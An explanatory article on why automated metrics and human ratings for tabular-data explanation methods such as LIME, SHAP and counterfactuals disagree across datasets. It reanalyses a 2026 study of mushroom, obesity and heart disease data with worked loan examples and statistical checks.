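# Why evaluations of explanation methods give different results on different tabular datasets

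## What does an evaluation of explanation methods measure?

Banks, hospitals and insurers use machine-learning models trained on tabular data, in which each row is a case (a loan application, a patient) and each column is a feature of that case. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to see why a particular case received its prediction. Explanation methods take a trained model and one case and return an account of the prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two methods can give different accounts of the same prediction. Other studies therefore compare the methods, using either automated metrics, which are scores calculated by a computer, or human judgments. Most comparisons use a handful of datasets, and their results often differ from one dataset to the next.

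The comparison matters in lending, for example, because a United States lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. If an explanation method used to select those reasons picks the wrong features, the applicant receives a wrong reason. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed such a method, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses it as its case study.

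### One loan, explained in two ways

Suppose a lender's model starts everyone at 43 points and adds points from four features. The lender approves anyone with 55 points or more. The table gives the points for each feature and the values for one applicant, who scores 53, two points short of approval. The average applicant scores 60. Few real models are this simple, but a reader can check every number in this one by hand.

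| Feature | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution, measured from the average | Contribution, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars a year) | 56 | 50 | +0.5 | +3 | +28 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | 45 | 30 | −0.6 | −9 | −27 |
| Credit history (years) | 6 | 10 | +1.5 | −6 | +9 |
| Missed payments (last two years) | 0 | 1 | −5 | +5 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns is a feature attribution, which gives one number per feature for its contribution to the prediction. The contributions measured from the average correctly sum to −7, the change from 60 to 53, and those measured from zero correctly sum to +10, the change from 43 to 53. Yet debt has the largest contribution and income the smallest in one column, while income has the largest in the other. The columns differ because they use different baseline values. A baseline value stands in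 for a feature when a method treats that feature as removed.

A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, is an altered version of the case that would get a different prediction. For example, if the applicant's debt payments had been 41 per cent of income instead of 45, the score would have been 55.4 and the lender would have approved the loan.

### How the methods obtain their numbers

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It generates many altered copies of the case and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

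SHAP starts from the average prediction and fills in the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because the order can matter, a feature's contribution is its average change over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, each contribution is the weight times the feature's difference from its average, which is the number in the "measured from the average" column.

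Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output, meaning how much the output changes when a feature rises slightly. In the loan model, the slope is the number of points per unit, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the "measured from zero" column. The slope can mislead where the output is flat. If the lender's model gave no further points for income above 50,000 dollars, the slope at 56,000 would be zero and income would get no credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a remedy called integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one, so that the contributions sum to the difference between the two predictions.

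Feature ablation, the simplest of these methods, replaces one feature with a baseline value, records how much the prediction changes, and repeats this for every feature. It reproduces one column of the loan table when the baseline values are averages, and the other column when they are zeros.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, as ways of simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the effect. The choice of summary matters when features interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a penalty of 4 applies only when a short credit history and heavy use of credit occur together. A Shapley-based method, from the same family as SHAP, assigns 2 to each feature, although changing either one alone would remove the full 4.

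### What the automated metrics compute

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses to make its prediction. The right answer usually isn't known, so most faithfulness metrics test an explanation by removing features. The simplest test replaces the value of the feature with the largest contribution and records how far the model's score moves. A larger movement means a better result for the explanation. In the loan example, the attribution measured from the average ranks debt first, and the one measured from zero ranks income first. Which one does better depends on the values the test uses to replace features. If it uses their averages, removing debt moves the score by 9 and removing income moves it by only 3, so the attribution measured from the average does better. If it uses zeros, removing debt moves the score by 27 and removing income moves it by 28, so the attribution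 measured from zero does better.

Other faithfulness metrics check whether the prediction holds when only the top features are kept, or whether the contributions predict the size of each change in the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They consider the general idea of faithfulness incomplete because it requires an explanation to be accurate without specifying exactly what claim about the model the explanation represents.

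Stability is how little an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. An applicant who earns a hundred dollars more should not receive an entirely new list of reasons. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) measures stability by making 20 slightly altered copies of each case, explaining them all, and reporting the average and largest difference from the original explanation. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that returned the same four numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

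Complexity metrics measure how widely an explanation spreads its contributions across features. Pereira and colleagues convert the contributions into shares, ignoring their signs, and compute the entropy of the shares. The entropy is zero when one feature has the entire share and highest when all features have equal shares. The loan attribution measured from the average scores 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features. The attribution measured from zero scores 1.00, so it is the simpler explanation by this metric.

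The two most common metrics for counterfactual explanations, the number of changed features and the distance from the original case, can also conflict. The loan applicant could secure approval with one change, by lengthening their credit history from six years to eight, or with two, by raising income by 2,000 dollars and cutting debt payments by two percentage points. If the lender's data span 40 years of credit history, 100,000 dollars of income and 100 percentage points of debt, the single change covers 5 per cent of its feature's range, while the other two cover 4 per cent in total. The first option therefore changes fewer features, but the second is closer to the original case. Neither metric accounts for the two years the applicant would have to wait for a longer credit history. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes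 that many counterfactual metrics conflict in this way, and that designers often build a method to do well on particular ones.

In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) found that authors use different names for the same criterion and the same name for different criteria. For instance, "sensitivity" in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark means instability, which is undesirable. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term for a desirable property: a feature that changes the prediction should receive a nonzero contribution.

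### What people can judge

Human evaluations usually ask people to rate explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed participants counterfactual explanations and asked whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Some lists are longer, such as the eight dimensions in *XAI-Arena* (2026), which include clarity, actionability and whether the explanation supports an appropriate level of trust.

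Decision tasks measure what people do with an explanation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, review cases and mark each as a risk or not. They recorded whether each decision was right and how long it took, and asked reviewers how confident they felt and whether the explanation was clear. In another kind of task, which is easier to run, people guess the model's answer from the explanation.

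These measures can disagree. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two styles of explanation for a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals. One style showed similar meals and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who had to guess the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals. Participants who had to judge the fat content themselves preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Human judgment of explanations can therefore vary with the question and the task, so a claim that a metric matches human judgment should name the question or the task.

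Some mismatch between ratings and faithfulness metrics is also likely even when both work as intended. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If a quirk in the lender's data had produced a model that takes points off for a long credit history, a faithful explanation would list the long history as a reason for denial, and most readers would find that implausible. An explanation that blamed debt instead would be more convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

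Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found such a case among eight variants of SHAP. The variant with a baseline of zero did best on their feature-removal test, yet its odds of a "clear" rating were 0.57 times the average. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the test to predict what analysts will find clear, but it is much weaker evidence against the test as a measure of faithfulness.

### What a correlation says

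To compare a metric with ratings, researchers usually compute a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points in a plot of one quantity against the other follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. If four explanations have metric scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's correlation is 1 because the orders are identical, but Pearson's is 0.89 because the points don't lie on a straight line. Kendall's correlation, another rank measure, compares the number of pairs that are in the same order on both quantities with the number that are in opposite orders. *TabReX* (2025), which is about the quality of generated tables, uses both rank measures to compare metrics with human orderings.

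The sign of a correlation between a metric and human ratings depends on the direction of each scale. Liedeker and colleagues' answer scale went from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so on the scale as printed a low number is a favorable rating. A metric–rating correlation is calculated across a set of explanations, each with a metric score and a human rating. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark on document understanding, instead correlates the rankings that different metrics give to explanation methods. Two of its faithfulness metrics showed no correlation with the others. This calculation uses no human ratings, so it shows only whether metrics agree with each other.

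### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The results depend on the dataset" can mean that a metric's scores are higher overall on one dataset than on another. It can also mean that there is a rank reversal, where method A scores better than method B on one dataset and worse on the other. Or it can mean that the metric–rating correlation changes, so that high scores go with high ratings on one dataset but not on the other.

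The invented numbers below show that each can happen without the others. Three methods each give one explanation for dataset A and one for dataset B, and the table gives three possible outcomes for B. Each cell lists the metric score, then the human rating, and higher is better for both.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B if only the scores shift | Dataset B if only the order changes | Dataset B if only the correlation changes |
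|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 / 4 | 0.50 / 4 | 0.40 / 2 | 0.80 / 2 |
| SHAP | 0.60 / 3 | 0.30 / 3 | 0.60 / 3 | 0.60 / 3 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 / 2 | 0.10 / 2 | 0.80 / 4 | 0.40 / 4 |
| Average metric score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best method by the metric | LIME | LIME | Feature ablation | LIME |
| Metric–rating correlation | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A rank reversal requires at least one method's score to change, so "only the order changes" means that the overall level of the scores stays the same. In that column, people's preferences reverse along with the metric's ranking, so the metric still predicts them perfectly. In the last column, the metric scores are identical to those of dataset A, so anyone who looked only at the metric would not notice a difference between the two.

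A shift in scores is the least informative of the three, because arithmetic alone can cause it. The highest possible entropy is 1.39 for a dataset with four features and 7.48 for one with 1,776, and the datasets in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark span that range. To allow for such differences, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues convert some of their metrics to ranks within each dataset and model before averaging. A rank reversal means that a lender that chose its explanation method using somebody else's data may have chosen the wrong one. A change in the metric–rating correlation affects whether the lender can rely on the metric and skip the study with people.

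Few studies are designed to test more than one of these claims. Liedeker and colleagues generated all their counterfactual explanations with a single method, so they could test whether the correlation changes between datasets but not whether the ranking of methods does. Pereira and colleagues could test for changes in ranking because they compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. They had no human participants, so they could not test whether people would have agreed with the rankings.

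## Do automated metrics track human ratings in the same way on different datasets?

In March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues compared seven metrics for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings on three tabular datasets and found that the relationship differed between datasets. On the mushroom dataset, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings. On the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, and on the heart disease dataset, none was statistically significant. One metric, diversity, correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom dataset and positively on the obesity dataset.

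### The explanations and the people who rated them

For the Mushroom dataset, a model predicts whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous from features such as its odour and cap colour. For Heart Disease, the model predicts whether a patient has the disease. For Obesity Levels, it predicts one of seven classes, from insufficient weight to obesity type III. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Estimation of Obesity Levels Based On Eating Habits and Physical Condition* lists 2,111 records for people in Mexico, Peru and Colombia, but 77 per cent of the data is synthetic.

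The researchers trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, on each dataset and generated all the counterfactuals with one method. They then clustered the counterfactuals by their metric scores and used the clusters to choose 85 (30 for Mushroom, 30 for Obesity Levels and 25 for Heart Disease). This spreads the sample across the range of scores, which makes a relationship with the ratings easier to detect. It may also make the correlations stronger than they would be among the counterfactuals the method typically produces.

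The researchers recruited 167 participants through the online platform Prolific. Each participant rated 12 explanations, giving 2,004 ratings in total and about 24 per explanation, enough to smooth out much of the difference in individual taste. Each rating covered the study's five questions, and the researchers also averaged the five answers into a single quality score.

The accuracy question is about whether the model predicted the right class, not about the explanation. A participant who thought the model had misclassified a mushroom would therefore lower the quality score of even a clear explanation. None of the metrics is likely to predict that part of the score well.

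### What the metrics calculate

The seven metrics include sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity, trust score and completeness. The table gives common formulas for four of them and applies each formula to the loan applicant's two ways to get approved: a credit history of eight years instead of six, or a slightly higher income with lower debt payments.

| Metric | Formula | Longer credit history | Higher income, lower debt |
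|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's range | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Completeness | Contributions of the changed features ÷ contributions of all the top features | 6 ÷ 23 = 0.26 | 12 ÷ 23 = 0.52 |
| Diversity | Average distance between the counterfactuals for one case | 0.09 for the pair | 0.09 for the pair |

The metric names can be misleading, because a high sparsity score here means many features changed, and a high proximity score means the counterfactual is far from the original case. Closeness is another distance-based metric.

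To measure completeness, Liedeker and colleagues take the five features with the largest absolute SHAP values and calculate what share of the sum of those values comes from features that the counterfactual changes. The loan model has only four features, so all four are included. Changing another feature can raise completeness but never lower it, so completeness tends to favour the long explanations that a preference for few changes would rule out.

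Several of these metrics also overlap, and the overlap depends on the data. Every feature in the Mushroom dataset is categorical, such as odour. If each change of category counts as a distance of 1, proximity equals the number of changed features, which is sparsity. Similar correlations between the two metrics and human ratings on Mushroom would then count as one finding.

The trust score has a different origin. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed it to flag predictions that a model may have got wrong. They first discard outliers from each class in the training data. The score is then

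trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the applicant with eight years of credit history is 0.06 away from the nearest approved applicant in the lender's data and 0.12 away from the nearest rejected one. The trust score is 0.12 / 0.06 = 2, and the model's approval looks reasonable. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.5, because the altered applicant would look more like the people the lender rejects. For a counterfactual, the score therefore measures how well the altered case fits in with real members of its new class.

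Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence did when the data had few or moderately many features, but it did less well with many features. They did not test whether people prefer explanations with high trust scores. The number of classes also affects what the score compares. With two classes, the "other" class is always the one that the original case belonged to. With the seven obesity classes, it is the nearest of the other six, and a person at overweight level I is unlikely to be far from somebody at level II.

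### The correlations on each dataset

Liedeker and colleagues correlated each metric with each of the five questions and with the overall quality score.

| Dataset | Explanations | Metrics with clear correlations | Size of the correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity, among others | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity Levels | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
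| Heart Disease | 25 | None | Weak, with mixed signs |
| All three together | 85 | Trust score | 0.307 |

With 30 explanations, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.36 to be statistically significant, so the ranges for Mushroom and Obesity Levels describe the strongest results rather than typical ones. A linear fit accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings at the strongest correlation, −0.64, but only 14 per cent at a correlation of 0.37.

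The two ranges mostly describe different metrics, so the contrast between −0.64 and 0.52 is less direct than it looks. The exception is diversity, which appears in both rows with opposite signs. It is the clearest example of a metric from which a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about people's preferences depending on the dataset. Sparsity is a weaker example because it had a clear relationship with ratings on Mushroom but no comparably clear one on Obesity Levels.

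The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the correlations across the three datasets, which averaged 0.31. Correlations of −0.31, 0 and +0.31, for example, would give this value. This is a large spread for correlations, which range from −1 to +1, although chance alone would produce some of it in samples of 25 to 30 explanations.

Combining the datasets hides most of these differences. Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven metrics had correlations with the quality score between -0.1 and 0.1. A negative relationship on one dataset may have cancelled out a positive one on another, so a reader who saw only the combined figures could wrongly conclude that the metrics were unrelated to the ratings.

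The trust score was the exception, with a correlation of 0.307 (p = 0.004), but that accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the quality score. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the datasets. If one dataset had both higher trust scores and higher ratings than the others, the combined correlation would be positive even if trust scores were unrelated to ratings within each dataset.

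Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may help explain why Obesity Levels differed from Mushroom and Heart Disease. It can't be the whole explanation, since those two both have two classes and only Mushroom had clear correlations between automated metrics and human ratings.

### Which way the ratings run

The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in explanations for the mushroom dataset, and fuller explanations for the obesity dataset. Both conclusions assume that high numbers are favourable ratings, but on the printed scale of 1 to 4, low numbers are favourable. The conclusions therefore hold only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. They do not say whether they did, and no later version of the paper or code that would show this appears to be public.

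| Result | Meaning if they reversed the scale | Meaning if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom: negative correlations for sparsity and proximity | People preferred fewer, smaller changes | People preferred more, larger changes |
| Obesity Levels: positive correlation for completeness | People preferred explanations that covered more of the important features | People preferred explanations that covered fewer of them |
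| All datasets: positive correlation for trust score | Higher trust scores went with better ratings | Higher trust scores went with worse ratings |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to replace human ratings with a metric, because if the researchers did not reverse the scale, the only metric with a significant overall correlation would give better scores to the explanations that people liked less.

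An earlier experiment offers mixed evidence. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions, on the same scale, about explanations of a credit-risk model. Participants considered about 35 per cent of the explanations with one feature sufficiently detailed, compared with 50 per cent of those with two and 60 per cent of those with three. If the researchers reversed the scale, the negative correlations mean that people rating mushroom explanations felt that fewer changes gave them more adequate detail, which would be odd.

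If they did not, the mushroom result fits the credit experiment, but the obesity result is surprising, because people would have been less satisfied with explanations that covered more of the important features. The credit figures also combine counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation. For counterfactuals alone, the number of features made little difference to how understandable people found them.

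The datasets disagree whether or not the scale was reversed. Reversing a scale changes the sign of every correlation but not its size, so a metric whose correlations have opposite signs on Mushroom and Obesity Levels would still have opposite signs, and the average standard deviation would still be 0.31. It remains uncertain which preference belongs to which dataset, and a designer should not cite the study as evidence that people want short explanations until somebody settles that.

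A smaller uncertainty is which type of correlation Liedeker and colleagues used. They name Pearson's correlation when they present the results but describe a rank-based correlation elsewhere in the paper. The choice could matter especially for the trust score, which is a ratio and can become very large when a counterfactual almost coincides with a training case. If the nearest approved loan applicant were at a distance of 0.001 instead of 0.06, the trust score in the example would rise from 2 to 120. One such value can dominate Pearson's correlation, but in a rank correlation it counts only as the highest rank. We can't tell from the reported p-value which type they used, because the standard test gives the same p-value for a correlation of that size whichever type it is.

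### Predicting ratings from several metrics

If people care about several properties at once, a combination of metrics could predict their ratings even when no single metric does. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 non-empty subsets of seven metrics. For each subset, they trained five types of model to predict the responses to each question and the quality score on each dataset, which makes 11,430 combinations of metrics, model, dataset and target.

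They tested the predictions by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the explanations into five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. Their measure of success was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of always guessing the average).

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average every time. Suppose five explanations have ratings of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Always guessing the average, 3, gives a total squared error of 2.5. A model that misses every rating by one point has a total squared error of 5, so its R² is 1 − 5 ÷ 2.5, or −1.

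Four of the five types of model had negative averages, and the fifth, generalised additive models, often failed to produce a solution.

| Model | Average R² | Squared error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.474 | 1.5 times |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.887 | 1.9 times |
| Linear regression | −1.253 | 2.3 times |
| XGBoost | −1.874 | 2.9 times |

The researchers illustrate the results with satisfaction ratings on Heart Disease. Linear regression had a negative R² for every combination of metrics, with an average of −0.972. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations. They averaged 0.067 across all combinations, and their best result, with three metrics, was 0.331. The researchers call this case representative, but random forests did much better here than their overall average of −0.474. The best result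 is also biased upward because it was selected as the highest of 127.

The example comes from Heart Disease, which is surprising because no single metric had a significant correlation on that dataset. One possible reason is that a random forest can find relationships that a correlation misses. For instance, if people were most satisfied with two changes and less satisfied with one or four, the correlation could be close to zero even though the number of changes predicted satisfaction quite well. However, 25 explanations are only weak evidence for any such pattern.

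### Why more metrics made the predictions worse

Linear regression predicted the Heart Disease satisfaction ratings slightly better as metrics were added, up to four, and then sharply worse. The best random forests used three or four metrics, and adding more made them worse too. Extra metrics hurt because a model has to estimate from the data how much weight to give each one, and there was very little data. In each round, the model was trained on 20 explanations and tested on five.

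If the metrics are unrelated to the ratings and both follow normal distributions, a linear regression trained on 20 explanations will still find small accidental patterns and use them in its predictions. Its expected R² is about −0.06 with one metric, −0.29 with four and −0.64 with seven. Each useless metric adds error, and the error grows faster as the number of metrics approaches the number of explanations. Overlapping metrics, such as sparsity and proximity, add another problem because the regression cannot separate their effects.

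Even a metric that contains some information improves predictions only if what it adds outweighs the error from estimating its weight, which is unlikely with only 20 explanations. A decline after three or four metrics is therefore to be expected in such a small sample, and a study with several hundred explanations might find that the fifth metric helped.

Calculating R² by cross-validation on a small sample could also make the results look worse than they are. scikit-learn's widely used *r2_score* gives a score of 0 for always guessing the average of the test ratings. In cross-validation, however, a model can only know the average of the ratings it trained on. *A note on adjusting R^2 for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) shows that guessing this training average therefore gives a negative R². When each test group contains a single case and the errors from all the groups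 are pooled, that R² is 1 − (n ÷ (n − 1))² for n cases, or −0.09 for 25 explanations.

The bias is much larger if researchers calculate R² separately for each test group and then average the results, which is common practice. *The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) compared the methods on simulated data and found that this averaging method was "dramatically downward biased" in small samples when it used the variation within each test group. With test groups of five, the ratings in one group may happen to be almost identical, and dividing by their tiny variation makes that group's R² hugely negative. If the ratings are normally distributed, guessing the training average gives an average R² of about −0.63 for 25 explanations in five groups, and −0.42 for 30.

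Liedeker and colleagues describe their measure as five-fold cross-validated R², which fits either way of calculating it. If they averaged R² over the five folds, the random forests, with an average R² of −0.474, did about as well as guessing the training average. Linear regression and XGBoost would still have done worse than guessing.

Hawinkel and colleagues give three possible reasons for a negative R²: the predictors contain too little information, the sample is too small to fit the model accurately, or the model is a poor match for the task. Liedeker and colleagues favour the first. They take the failure of larger combinations of metrics as a sign of structural limitations, meaning that the metrics don't measure what matters to people. Their test can't distinguish that from a shortage of data, which they suggest is the likely reason for XGBoost's poor performance. But it does support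 the practical conclusion that a team with 25 or 30 rated explanations from a new dataset should not expect to train a model that predicts the rest of the ratings from these metrics.

The question about the rating scale does not matter here, because a model that can predict an answer can predict five minus that answer equally well.

### The limits that the researchers name

Liedeker and colleagues say that their sample was too small to detect small or medium-sized relationships. This matters most for Heart Disease, where a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten with 25 explanations. The absence of significant results there therefore does not mean that the metrics were unrelated to the ratings. The small sample is a weaker reason to dismiss the strong correlations on Mushroom.

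They also used only one method to generate the counterfactuals. They argue that a counterfactual's validity shouldn't depend on how it was produced, and that their analysis would work for any method. But the method determines which explanations people see. If it changed one or two features for most mushrooms and five or six for most people in the obesity data, participants would have been judging different ranges of length, and they might reasonably have wanted longer explanations for one dataset and shorter ones for the other. Testing a second method on the same three datasets would show whether the pattern comes from the datasets or from how this method behaves on them.

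Three datasets are also too few to show which property of a dataset matters. Mushroom and Obesity Levels differ in subject, number of classes and whether the features are categories or numbers, and any of these differences could have affected the correlations. How people imagine using an explanation could also have affected them. Learning that more exercise would put someone in a lower weight class can sound like advice, but nobody can act on learning that a mushroom with a different odour would be edible. The researchers note that none of their metrics measures whether a person could act on an explanation.

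The participants were members of the public, and the study did not test what they knew about mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. Someone who knows little about mushrooms may judge an explanation by how easy it is to read, whereas a mycologist would notice whether it mentioned the right features. The researchers leave open whether experts' ratings would follow the same pattern. A hospital choosing explanations for its cardiologists would need ratings from cardiologists, but the study's only evidence on heart disease is lay people's ratings of 25 explanations.

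## Could the differences between datasets be chance or a product of the statistics?

Chance is unlikely to explain all the differences that Liedeker and colleagues found between their three datasets. The best evidence for this is the change of sign in the diversity metric between Mushroom and Obesity Levels. However, chance could easily explain some of the others. Even a real difference between two correlations does not necessarily mean that people wanted different things from the explanations.

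### How much a correlation varies by chance

Suppose a metric had exactly the same relationship with ratings on every dataset. Each sample of 30 explanations would still give a somewhat different correlation. To work out how different, statisticians convert the correlation r with Fisher's transformation:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.1 stays at about 0.1, while 0.9 becomes 1.47. The conversion helps because the chance variation in r depends on the true correlation, whereas z has nearly the same standard error whatever the true correlation is:

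standard error of z = 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

The standard error of z is 0.19 for 30 explanations and 0.21 for 25. About 95 per cent of samples give a z within two standard errors of the true value, which gives the significance threshold of about ±0.36 for 30 explanations. Chance variation also affects studies of other metrics. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, describes wide confidence intervals for correlations between summarisation metrics and human judgments.

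The correlations in Liedeker and colleagues' study had an average standard deviation of 0.31 across the three datasets. That is nearly twice the roughly 0.17 that chance alone would produce in samples of these sizes if every true correlation were zero.

How surprising that is depends on how many separate results went into the average. Seven metrics and six scores (the five questions and the overall quality score) give 42 correlations per dataset. Chance would produce an average spread of 0.31 about 7 per cent of the time if the 42 were all one result repeated, less than 1 per cent of the time if they were equivalent to three independent results, and almost never if they were all independent. The metrics overlap, but probably not so much that they amount to a single result. At least some of the true correlations therefore probably differ from zero or from each other, though the average can't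 show which ones.

### The reversal in diversity

Liedeker and colleagues calculate diversity from the features changed in a single counterfactual, whereas the common formula compares several counterfactuals. Their score is high when the changed features carry unrelated information. In the loan example, changing income and missed payments would score higher than changing two features that usually rise and fall together.

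Diversity is among the metrics with correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 on Mushroom and 0.37 to 0.52 on Obesity Levels. A cautious test uses the weakest value from each range:

- −0.38 becomes z = −0.40, and 0.37 becomes z = 0.39, a difference of 0.79.
- The standard error of the difference is √(1/27 + 1/27) = 0.27.
- The difference is therefore 0.79 ÷ 0.27 = 2.9 standard errors.

If the true correlations were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about four times in 1,000. Uncertainty about the direction of the rating scale does not affect this result. If the researchers used rank correlations, the standard error would be about 3 per cent larger, and the test statistic would be 2.8.

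No direct test of the difference between correlations supports a contrast between Mushroom and Heart Disease. A correlation that is significant on one dataset and not on the other does not show that a metric works differently on the two. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call this inference a fallacy and recommend testing the difference directly. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* gives an example with two groups of 120 observations, where a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, although the two are practically identical.

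If a metric's correlation on Heart Disease were zero, its correlation on Mushroom would have to be beyond ±0.51 for the difference to be significant. Some Mushroom correlations are that strong, but those near −0.38 are not.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

The calculation for diversity assumes that someone chose the comparison in advance. But the comparison stands out because its correlations have opposite signs, and a search through many correlations will turn up some striking contrasts by chance. With 42 correlations per dataset, about two would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if no metric were related to the ratings.

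A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. The result depends on which comparisons count.

| Comparisons included | Number | Corrected p-value for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity only, on one score, Mushroom against Obesity Levels | 1 | 0.004 |
| All seven metrics on one score, Mushroom against Obesity Levels | 7 | 0.03 |
| All seven metrics on one score, every pair of datasets | 21 | 0.08 |
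| All seven metrics on all six scores, Mushroom against Obesity Levels | 42 | 0.16 |
| All seven metrics on all six scores, every pair of datasets | 126 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are too strict because the six scores overlap heavily. A single underlying factor accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in the answers to the five questions, and the sixth score is the average of those answers. The second and third rows are fairer, and one is below the usual threshold of 0.05 while the other is above it.

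These figures are also based on the weakest correlations in each range. If diversity's correlations were near the middle of their ranges, at about −0.5 and 0.45, the difference would be 3.8 standard errors, and its p-value would be 0.02 even after correction for all 126 comparisons.

The Mushroom results are also less impressive than they look, because sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity all describe the same 30 explanations. If a few unusual mushrooms had, by chance, both many changes and extreme ratings, several metrics would correlate strongly with the ratings at once.

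The raw ratings would allow a better test. A researcher could shuffle the ratings among the explanations within each dataset, keeping each explanation's six scores together, then recalculate all the correlations, and repeat both steps thousands of times. Because this shuffling preserves the overlap among metrics and scores, the results would show how often chance produces a spread of 0.31 with that overlap present.

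### Unreliable ratings make correlations smaller

Two people can give the same explanation different ratings, so an average rating contains some noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between explanations. When a computer calculates the metric exactly, the effect of noise in the ratings is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

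With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42. Liedeker and colleagues report, without giving figures, that individual raters agreed little and that the averages were more reliable, though still only modestly.

Differences in reliability can therefore make the same metric look better on one dataset than on another. The next table combines the actual standard deviation of the quality scores on each dataset with an invented amount of noise, a standard deviation of 0.12 in each average rating.

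| Dataset | Standard deviation of quality scores | Reliability with this noise | A true correlation of 0.6 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Heart Disease | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Obesity Levels | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Noise is a poor explanation for the pattern. If the noise was similar on all three datasets, it would have weakened the correlations most on Mushroom, but Mushroom had the strongest correlations.

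Measurement error can't explain the opposite signs either, unless the two quantities share the same error. Otherwise, it only multiplies the correlation by a positive number, which never changes the sign. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that shared error can turn a negative correlation positive. That could happen if the same person rated both an explanation's complexity and its quality, because a generous rater would raise both numbers. It is unlikely here because a computer produced one number and people produced the other.

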